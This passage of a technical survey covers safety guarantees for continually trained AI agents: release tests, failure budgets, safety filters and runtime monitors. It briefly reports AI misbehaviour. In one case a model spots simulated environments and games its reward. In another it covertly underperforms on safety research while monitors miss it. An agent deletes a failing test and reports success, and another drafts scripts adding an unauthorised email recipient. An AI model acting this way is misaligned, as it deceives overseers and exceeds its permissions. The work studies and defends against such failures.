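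A/B tests address part of this problem by assigning users to versions at random, so differences between the groups tend to cancel out. But the result applies only to the users and period tested, and a week-long trial will miss a gradual loss of vigilance. An attacker who adapts to the agent is harder still to handle. The adversarial method of Ganguly and colleagues gives a guarantee only where engineers control the adversary during training.

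Unlike a room or a machine, a model may react to being trained or tested. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that a model can do worse work on some kinds of task without saying so, and that monitors can mostly miss it. Good results in a test environment are therefore weaker evidence about live use than the same number of measurements would be for a machine.

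An agent's surroundings also change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* measures what happens when developers give an agent more tools, written skills or specialist helper agents while its weights stay the same. Across 802 tasks, leading agents could lose the ability to do things they had done before because they had more options. The largest drop on earlier tasks was 34.7%, after developers added more helper agents. So an agent's safety record may not apply after a routine software update, even if nobody has retrained the model.

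Composer's training partly avoids stale data because almost all of its data comes from the current checkpoint. However, this gives each version only a few hours to accumulate its own data.

### Rules that stop governing actions

A limit such as |x| ≤ 2 means the same thing at every step. An agent's limits are usually sentences, and they can lose their effect during a task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this *constraint drift*. They study systems of several cooperating agents and distinguish five forms, with examples from coding:

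- **Memory:** the instruction "do not delete outside auth", which protects everything except the login code, becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary.
- **Authority:** an agent with permission to read files passes on a task, and the next agent treats it as permission to edit them.
- **Information flow:** a secret key ends up in a message between agents.
- **Accountability:** the log records a deletion but contains no evidence that anyone authorised it.
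- **Utility:** the agent deletes a failing test and reports success.

Deleting a test is especially dangerous in online training because, if it raises the reward, each update makes the agent more likely to do it again. In control, breaking a limit can also lower the cost, but the learner calculates the limit separately from the cost and rejects the action.

An agent can lose track of its task when its context is reset. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which one of the company's agents had its context reset partway through a task. The agent then turned to an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the surrounding software reload both the task and the permissions before the agent may use a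 tool again.

Li, Ma and colleagues propose something similar for all critical actions. They would store each rule outside the model, with a defined scope and expiry date, and have software check actions against the current rules. In training, they would compare usefulness only among runs that followed every mandatory rule, so that a better result could never make up for a violation.

They tested a reduced version by replaying 4,979 recorded runs from fields such as healthcare and finance. The table shows the share of runs that leaked sensitive information.

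| | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on final output only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Checks on all three channels | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The output filter barely changed the total, but a developer who looked only at final answers would conclude that it had nearly solved the problem. The result is good evidence for putting checks where information moves, but weaker evidence about online learning, because recorded agents cannot adapt to the checks. Composer's history suggests that a live learner would look for gaps in them.

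The replay also shows the familiar conflict between safety and performance. A policy that removed everything leaked nothing but kept none of the permitted information. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information but leaked forbidden content in 1.7% of cases. Choosing the selective policy required labels that distinguish permitted from forbidden information, which an instruction like "be careful with this data" does not provide.

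### Starting points and mistakes that last

A developer would naturally choose the checkpoint now in use as the starting safe policy. It has passed tests and served many users, but that record describes its average behaviour and does not measure how much slack is left for exploring.

The current checkpoint also changes with every update, so it is not a fixed reference. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews evidence that language models forget earlier abilities when developers train them on one task after another, although mixing in old examples reduces the forgetting. Small updates can therefore add up to a large change. If every five-hour update lowered a safety score by 0.1 percentage points, too little for most tests to detect, the score would fall by 10 points in about three weeks. Comparing each version with the same frozen checkpoint would reveal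 a decline that comparisons with the previous version miss.

Deployed agents' mistakes also last longer. In a stable linear system, the effect of any disturbance fades, and most safe RL algorithms start each episode afresh. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, can't rely on either. Resetting a phone completely takes several minutes, so the system usually returns to the home screen between tasks and leaves changed files in place. Even a complete reset can't retract social media posts, because they are outside the phone.

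Researchers have long looked for ways around this. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a learner trained a second policy to return it to its starting position after each attempt, which let it practise without outside help where its actions were reversible. In another task, it could knock a puck out of reach and then had to request a full reset.

In *No Reset* (2026), Romain Froger and colleagues examined how missing resets affect language-model agents. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes how Froger's team linked tasks from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which files, memory and conversation history carried over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable as old context and errors accumulated. Training on whole sequences improved reliability, even on kinds of task the agents had not trained on.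 Tests on separate tasks may therefore overstate how safely an agent will behave in a long session.

Robots show a similar pattern. *CRONOS* (2026) compares robot policies trained with and without regular scene resets on sequences of four tasks. Both did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% when trained with them.

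Frequent resets would give deployed agents something like SafeOpt's ability to return to its safe seed, but they also destroy useful work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, finds that resetting the code environment helps agents whose accumulated work is poor and hurts those whose work is good. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that five research agents reached valid solutions sooner when they kept their history, though their final results were not consistently better. In the OpenAI incident, a reset came just before the agent left its task. Restoring a saved copy of the files while keeping the instructions and permissions would be closer to what SafeOpt does, as long as the agent has not affected anything outside those files.

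### Where the method transfers: a few measured settings

The assumptions are much easier to meet when the learner adjusts a few settings around the model instead of its weights. Suppose an office agent acts without asking when its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold, currently 0.90. Users reverse 1.0% of its actions, and the company wants to keep this below 2%. A lower threshold would save users time but probably cause more errors.

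This is a SafeOpt problem with one setting. A trial consists of running the agent for a day at a new threshold. With 10,000 actions a day, the measured reversal rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so an allowance of 0.5 points for noise is generous. Suppose the engineer can also justify assuming that the true rate rises by at most 0.1 points for each 0.01 cut in the threshold. LoSBO's rule then certifies every threshold down to 0.85, because

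1.0 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.0

If a trial at 0.85 gives a reversal rate of 1.2%, the rule certifies three more steps, down to 0.82.

Here the unknown is a single curve, users' reversals measure the constraint directly, and the current threshold is a safe starting policy with a known slack of 1 point. If a trial goes badly, the engineer can restore the old threshold at once. It may also be reasonable to assume that a lower threshold never reduces errors, which is the kind of monotonicity that Losalka and Scarlett use to control regret. The same approach could tune two or three settings together, such as a spending budget and the number of files an agent may change without approval, but the search becomes impractical with many more settings.

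Linear control itself may suit some of these tasks. For example, an operator who runs many agents on a shared server could keep the server's load within limits by adjusting how many agents work at once. The load is the state, the number of active agents is the input, and the relationship between them may be close to linear near normal operation. The operator would still need a credible upper limit on sudden surges from other users.

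The certificate in the office example limits only the rate of reversals, so at 10,000 actions a day, a 2% limit still allows 200 reversals. That may be acceptable for misfiled documents but not for payments to the wrong account. For irreversible actions, a fixed cap is more useful. Software that blocks the agent's twenty-first external email in an hour guarantees that it sends at most 20, whatever it has learned, though those 20 could still do harm. Reversals also measure only the mistakes that users notice, so a badly chosen score could mislead this learner just as it misled the one that crashed the drone.

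Retraining the model undermines the certificate, because the curve relating threshold to error rate applies to only one checkpoint. At the rate Composer is updated, a one-day trial would average results from four or five checkpoints. An engineer would need to freeze the weights while tuning the settings, then return to a cautious threshold and measure again after each update.

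## Testing each update instead of modelling the world

A developer who can't model how users, files and attackers will respond to an agent can still measure how often one checkpoint misbehaves. The confidence bound covers a single number, the checkpoint's average violation score, estimated from a sample of tasks. The bound's width depends on the number of tasks and the spread of their scores, not on the size of the model. But the developer has to run a new *release test* after every update.

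### A release test with a proof

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this idea to language models. Their algorithm, *HC-RLHF*, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons between answers. For each pair of answers, annotators mark which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. HC-RLHF fits a *reward model* to the helpfulness labels and a *cost model* to the harmfulness labels. The cost model gives answer y to prompt x a score C(x, y), and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will consider worse:

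P(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y₂) − C(x, y₁)))

A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%.

The algorithm sets some prompts aside for the test and trains on the rest. An earlier method, *Safe RLHF*, maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold τ. HC-RLHF trains more pessimistically and requires

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

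K is larger when δ is smaller or there are fewer samples. Suppose each training batch has 100 answers, the test has 4,000, the standard deviation is 5 and δ is 0.1. With the paper's settings, K is about 0.56, so the average cost in training has to be 2.8 below τ. The margin is there because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts and tends to select versions that look safe by luck.

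The finished candidate then answers the m prompts that the algorithm set aside. From their average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the test computes an upper bound on the true expected cost:

U = C̄ + t s / √m

Here, t is the value that a Student's t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. In the example, t is 1.28 and the margin is 0.10. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

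Under the theorem, HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose expected cost is above τ. An unsafe candidate can pass only if U falls below its true expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ because the test prompts had no influence on training. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee belong to the *Seldonian framework*, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The formula for U assumes that C̄ is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. If costs have known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality can replace this formula.

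The theorem limits the chance that an unsafe candidate passes, not the share of released models that are unsafe. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are safe and always pass, while each of the other 90 has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 4.5 unsafe models pass, so they make up almost a third of all releases.

### How much the experiments support

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on the small models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. In 30 trials with the smallest model, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. This is barely enough evidence for the promised failure rate of at most 10%, since a method that failed 10% of the time would still have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent trials. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials support the pessimistic training but do not show that the test can stop an unsafe model.

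Another experiment, with Llama, lowered the cost threshold from 0 to −12. In a single trial at each threshold, both methods met 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's extra caution did not make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

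The guarantee covers only the average score of a learned cost model, before release, on prompts like those in the test. The cost model may be wrong about what people would consider harmful, and its zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits them. A developer would therefore have to read answers that score near τ to find out what the threshold means.

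If harmless answers score −10 and disastrous ones score 20, a model that gives disastrous answers 30% of the time has an average score of −1 and meets a threshold of 0. Scoring each answer 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise avoids this problem, because the average is then the violation rate.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

A developer can also count bad cases during training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tune a model on a new task while limiting the damage to a fixed set of prompts with safe answers. For each of these examples, Δ measures how far the log-probability of the safe answer has fallen below its value in a reference model. The chance constraint is

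share of examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

With the paper's settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely.

The share of violations changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The method instead limits the average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), which is never smaller than that share. With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, this expression equals 10Δ for examples that get worse and 0 for the others. In the experiments, the constraint therefore capped the average worsening at 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is much stricter than the original limit, because the cap is reached if only 1% of the examples have Δ = 0.5.

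Let g be this average minus α, so that the model is within the limit when g ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −∇L, where L is the loss on the new task. The method uses the closest direction d that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg

which is d = −∇L − λ∇g, with

λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

For example, if a model has two weights, with −∇L = (3, 2), ∇g = (0, 1) and κg = −0.5, the ordinary update would raise g at a rate of 2, but the rule allows only 0.5. The correction gives λ = 1.5 and d = (3, 0.5), so the second weight changes more slowly and the first changes at the same rate as before. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so a single step can use up the remaining slack but, to a first approximation, cannot exceed it.

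This protection requires exact values of g and its gradient. Practical training estimates them from small random batches (*minibatches*), so exact feasibility is lost. For example, if 5% of the examples exceed the threshold, a batch of ten contains none of them about 60% of the time. The paper suggests a buffer, which works like the safety margins in control.

The test used three models, each first trained on safe answers and then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier judged the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. The table shows averages over three runs for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

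| Version of the model | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 0.280 |
| After safety training | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Fine-tuned without protection | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| Fine-tuned with SafeGrad, another defence | 0.495 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned with the chance constraint | 0.360 | 0.267 |

The constraint kept harmful responses near their level after safety training, but prevented most of the gain in accuracy. The final model was slightly worse at mathematics than the original. On SST-2, a simpler task of classifying film reviews, the constraint reduced accuracy much less, from 0.973 to 0.957, and lowered the level of harmful responses from 0.546 to 0.340.

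The result also depends on the reference model. The constraint limits only how much worse than the reference a model can get, so a model trained from a poor reference can remain poor. Safety training *raised* the harmful share for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.553 to 0.786, and the constrained model finished at 0.794 after the mathematics task.

The method is supervised fine-tuning on a fixed safety set, and each step takes about twice as long as usual. In online RL, an agent may fail in situations that a fixed set doesn't contain. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own current outputs, but leave this to future work.

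### A test every five hours

At Cursor's fastest release cycle, a developer would run 1,752 tests a year. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to about 88 unsafe releases a year in expectation if every candidate is unsafe, and about four if one in 20 is.

By the union bound, setting δ = 0.05 / 1,752, or about 0.00003 per test, keeps the risk of any unsafe release in a year to at most 5%. This is practical for an average score. The margin rises from 1.6 to 4.0 standard errors, so a test needs about six times as many prompts to keep the margin the same size. However, the normal approximation is less reliable that far into the tail.

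Rare violations are harder to rule out. If a model breaks a rule with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean record of n trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to public safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest test the paper reviews, the bound is 0.14%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Bringing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts.

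At the stricter δ for a year of releases, each test would need about 10,500 clean trials to certify a rate below 0.1%, or 18 million trials a year across all tests. For a rate below one in a million, each test would need more than 10 million. A test that allows no failures also rejects many models whose true rate is below the limit. A model needs a true rate of about 0.007%, one-fifteenth of the limit, to have an even chance of passing all 10,500 trials.

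Testing independent safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result for systems that fail only when several components fail together. If an accident requires three safeguards to fail on the same task, 1,000 clean tests of each give the same bound on the accident rate as 3,000 clean tests of the whole system. This holds even if the safeguards' failures are correlated, because the accident cannot be more common than the failure of any one safeguard.

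### Spending a failure budget

If a developer doesn't know how many updates there will be, the allowance can instead shrink from test to test, as in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test of whether a new version beats the old one on a chosen score.

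Suppose test number k accepts a bad update with probability at most α(k), whatever happened in earlier tests. As with Li and colleagues' budget of p/(2e²) for episode e, the total risk is at most δ if the α(k) add up to no more than δ. One suitable choice is

α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.025 for the first test and 0.0083 for the next, and the total never exceeds 0.05. The developer also has to count failed and interrupted tests toward this total, because repeated testing could otherwise let a bad candidate pass.

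| Promise | δ for test 1,752 | Clean trials needed to certify a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% risk for that test alone | 0.05 | 3,000 |
| 5% risk over one year | 0.00003 | 10,500 |
| 5% risk over an unlimited run | 0.00000002 | 17,900 |

The number of trials grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of δ. But if the size of the test stays fixed, good updates become harder to approve. Wu and colleagues calculated that, for a modest improvement and at most 512 observations, the chance of approval falls from 29% at a level of 0.05 to 5% at the level for the tenth test. They also prove that when each test can provide only limited evidence, the expected number of updates over an endless run is finite. A developer who wants to keep improving the model therefore needs larger tests over time.

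Their simulations show mixed benefits from the failure budget. On a numerical integration task, a learner that adopted any version scoring better on eight examples made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the failure budget, no run had such a change, but the learner needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every update at a constant 5% level also led to no useless or harmful changes on this task, and it needed fewer evaluations than the failure budget.

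In another experiment, the method was applied to an image classifier, with 25,000 comparisons per test. An update that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points passed. The next one failed, because it had gained 0.43 points on development data but lost 0.02 in the test. Each test took about half a minute, compared with about four hours for all the training. An agent whose tasks take hours would take far longer to test.

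### Stopping early and reusing the test

A developer who watches results arrive may want to stop as soon as they look good. With an ordinary test, each look adds another chance of mistaking luck for an improvement. *Anytime-valid* tests avoid this by using the same betting argument as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' confidence sets.

The developer can start with a wealth of 1 and run the old and new versions on the same tasks. The wealth grows by 25% when only the new version succeeds, shrinks by 25% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The developer can therefore check after every task and approve the update once the wealth reaches 1/α. This takes at least 14 tasks on which only the new version succeeds when α = 0.05, and at least 47 when α = 0.00003.

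Reusing test prompts creates another problem, because a developer who learns which ones a model failed can train the next version to pass them without making it safer in general. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for medical software and lets the developer see only whether each update passed. With T updates, the possible histories of passes and failures lead to at most 2ᵀ − 1 different tests, or 1,023 for ten updates. Dividing the total risk among all these tests protects against overfitting.

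For 1,752 updates, this simple correction would require the model to answer about 1.2 million prompts without a failure to certify a failure rate below 0.1%. That is far fewer than 18 million fresh prompts, but the model would have to answer all 1.2 million in every test. Feng and colleagues reduce this requirement by passing on an approved update's share of the error allowance to later tests, and by using the similarity between successive models. The calculation would no longer be valid if a list of failed prompts leaked even once.

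### Small losses that add up

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how small losses add up over successive approved updates, a problem known from drug trials as *bio-creep*. In one simulation, the two measures of a diagnostic model were the shares of sick and healthy patients it classified correctly. A new version could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched roles each time, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

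When a policy compared each candidate only with the current version, it repeatedly approved such updates. Comparing each candidate with all previously approved versions controlled the decline. The paper also proposes limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so that approvals remain possible over a long run. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 per 15 time points. At one update every five hours, this would permit about 23 bad approvals a year, so a moving window gives a much weaker guarantee than a lifetime budget.

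An update can also fix some tasks and break others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for such updates when an agent changes its *harness* (its prompts, tools and surrounding code) and the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks and a new harness fixes a quarter of these failures, which adds 0.05 to the overall success rate. If success rates on the other tasks change by no more than 0.03 on average, this lowers the overall rate by at most 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. The new harness is then better overall by at least 0.026, before any allowance for test error.

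This rule rejects every update, even helpful ones, once the agent is very good. If the agent fails only 2% of its tasks, an update can gain at most 0.02, but the possible loss is 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.029. Cai and colleagues therefore propose an alternative rule that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

A release test accepts or rejects a whole checkpoint. *Conformal* methods can instead use part of an update. They use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a limit, without a model of how the cases arise. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this approach to mix a new policy with a safe one. In situation x, their mixed policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

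min(π_new(a | x), β π_safe(a | x))

A small β keeps the agent close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy.

Suppose the safe policy runs a familiar command 90% of the time and a faster one 10% of the time, while the new policy runs them 40% and 60% of the time. With β = 2, the formula gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent uses the faster command a third of the time. If the familiar command breaks a rule in 1% of cases and the faster one in 5%, the agent's violation rate is 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for the safe policy and 3.4% for the new one.

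The developer can estimate this rate from the safe policy's records, without running the mixed policy. Each use of the faster command is counted 3.3 times, because the mixed policy would use it 3.3 times as often. The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it until the weighted violation rate, with an allowance for a worst-case result on the next task, reaches the limit. The expected violation rate can then exceed the limit by at most an amount that depends on how much β would change if one past case were different.

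This avoids modelling the world because the developer knows how likely each policy is to choose each action. But in long tasks, a few records can dominate the estimate. If the mixed policy is 1.1 times as likely as the safe one to choose each of 100 actions in a session, that session gets a weight of almost 14,000. Prinster and colleagues also have to approximate the weights in practice.

The experiments used a 14-million-parameter model that proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. The method limited this share, and setting the limit above 60% slightly improved the results by reducing wasted trials. Limits that high are far too loose for a deployed agent. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it does not protect any particular user.

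### When live use differs from the test

HC-RLHF and conformal policy control both assume that live prompts resemble those in the data. Even a small difference matters when the permitted violation rate is low. If 1% of tasks change to a kind that always causes a violation, the rate rises by up to 1 percentage point, ten times a certified limit of 0.1%. Cai and colleagues subtract the total amount of such change from their guaranteed improvement, but the developer needs a credible bound on that amount, and users or attackers may change their behaviour in response to the update.

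*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent designed for this situation. The base model stays frozen, and each change to a small adapter or the surrounding software must pass an anytime-valid test. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when the agent produces the data it learns from. On 52 coding tasks, the system solved four or five more than a comparison version with the same base model. But the controller that tests software changes was too slow to include in the live runs, so those runs are not evidence that its tests work.

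Monitoring after release can detect some of these changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when the lower bound on the average risk after release exceeds the upper bound on the risk before release by more than a set tolerance. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses a betting test for agents that search for information and call tools. The test's wealth grows when the measured risk exceeds its target, and the agent stops or hands over to a person when the wealth reaches 1/δ. The probability of a false alarm is then at most δ, however often the software checks.

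Limiting false alarms does not ensure quick detection. Suppose an update raises the violation rate from 0.1% to 1%. Even a betting alarm designed for exactly that change, with δ = 0.05, would need more than 200 tasks on average to detect it, and about two of those tasks would have caused violations.

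## Blocking unsafe actions while the policy learns

An alarm that tracks violation rates can go off only after some violations have happened. A developer can instead use software to check each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and replace or block the unsafe ones. The policy can then learn in any way and propose any action.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

In control engineering, such a check is called a *safety filter*. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a *predictive* safety filter, which allows an action only if some plan could still bring the system to a known safe set after it without breaking a limit. Simpler filters test only one fixed *backup policy*, such as full braking.

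Suppose a vehicle is 20 m from a wall and moving towards it at 6 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², so stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres. The filter checks one action per second, and the learner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². One second later the vehicle would be 13 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s, and would need 16 m to stop. The filter therefore rejects the action, even though the vehicle would still be well short of the wall when it ended.

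Filters differ in what they do after rejecting a proposed action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. In one of them, *model predictive shielding*, the backup policy takes over and the vehicle brakes fully. The predictive safety filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposal, which here is to accelerate at 1.3 m/s². The vehicle is then 13.35 m from the wall and needs 13.32 m to stop. Schiffer and Janson's clipping also picks the closest safe action, but it checks only the next state.

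Every approved action comes with a complete plan for stopping. If the filter finds no new plan at the next check, it follows the rest of the old one. Like the rover's returnability condition, this ensures that a safe next move always exists. The stopping plan does not depend on the learner's policy, so the policy does not have to change slowly, and a developer could replace all of it between two steps.

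This approach can be too cautious. For example, a filter whose backup policy brakes in a straight line will reject the learner's turn into a side street even when the turn is safe. Kim and colleagues show that the *gatekeeper* method reduces this problem by testing what happens if the learner's policy runs for longer before the backup takes over. It accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more. However, it has to predict the learner's next several actions, which is harder when the learner explores at random.

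### What the guarantee requires

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove a whole-run guarantee for states and inputs, at a chosen probability and whatever the learner proposes. The main conditions are:

- The engineer knows a safe set and a controller that keeps the system safe once it is there.
- With the chosen probability, a bound on the model's error holds at every step of the run.
- Feedback can shrink small deviations from a plan.
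- A safe plan exists at the start.

The error bound also has to be small enough for the safety margin. The theorem states that a small enough bound exists but does not give its value, so Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margin for their experiment by simulation.

The filter can approve an unsafe action if its model is wrong. In the vehicle example, if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 1.5 m/s², the approved acceleration of 1.3 m/s² ends with the vehicle hitting the wall at 3.6 m/s. A pessimistic filter that allowed for brakes this weak would have approved at most 0.43 m/s². A later paper by the same researchers, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), warns that minor deviations from the model can make such filters fail. It adds a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

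In the 2018 experiment, a learner had to swing a simulated pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The filter's margin grew with the planning distance, from 2% of each limit one step ahead to 38% at 20 steps. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

A *shield* applies the same idea to rules about sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action three times in a row. If the agent has turned left twice and proposes a third left turn, the shield could make it turn right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields automatically from such rules and a simplified model of the environment. The method works with any learning algorithm,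 but someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

### Written rules for language-model agents

A filter could check that a snapshot contains a file before letting a coding agent delete it, but no backup policy can retrieve a sent email. Safeguards for language-model agents therefore often use rules about individual actions.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider.

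Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on instructions covering 25 kinds of risky code. The agent produced 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two of the categories, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for, and the rate is 91% without those categories. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. The rules were written from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the result is weak evidence about unanticipated risks.

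In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable, with 71% recall on household hazards. One banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

AgentSpec makes no probability statement. It promises only that when a trigger occurs and the check comes back positive, the response follows.

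### Estimating the risk ahead

Some dangers build up over several harmless steps, such as turning on a stove, leaving the kitchen and staying away. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, is designed to intervene before the last step. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another in recorded runs. From these counts it builds a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, and uses it to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

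The results for household tasks show how much the choice of threshold and response matters.

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

On both measures, warning the agent worked better than stopping it at 0.5. But a warning is only text, and the model may not follow it.

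ProbGuard reports false-alarm rates from a driving simulator. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe drives, but it raised them on 75% of safe drives at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7. At 0.3 it also warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, but in one of them the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late for a car to brake.

A theorem bounds the error of the estimated probability, given enough recordings. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for each household task. The experiments used 30, so their estimates have no such guarantee. Even with enough recordings, the true probability could be 0.8 when the estimate is 0.9, and the theorem does not cover errors from leaving out an important fact.

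If the agent keeps learning, each policy update can also make ProbGuard's model wrong, because the model describes what the agent tends to do next. The vehicle's filter avoids this problem because it relies on how the vehicle responds to an action, which stays the same when the policy changes.

### Three checks at three times

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argued in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover everything, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms. Before it sets off, a *user layer* checks its plan against the caregiver's request, the rules and ethical limits. Once it has sensor data on its surroundings, an *operational layer* checks whether it may act there, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure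 is under way. While it moves, a *functional layer* stops it from hitting a resident or pressing too hard with its arm.

If the layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

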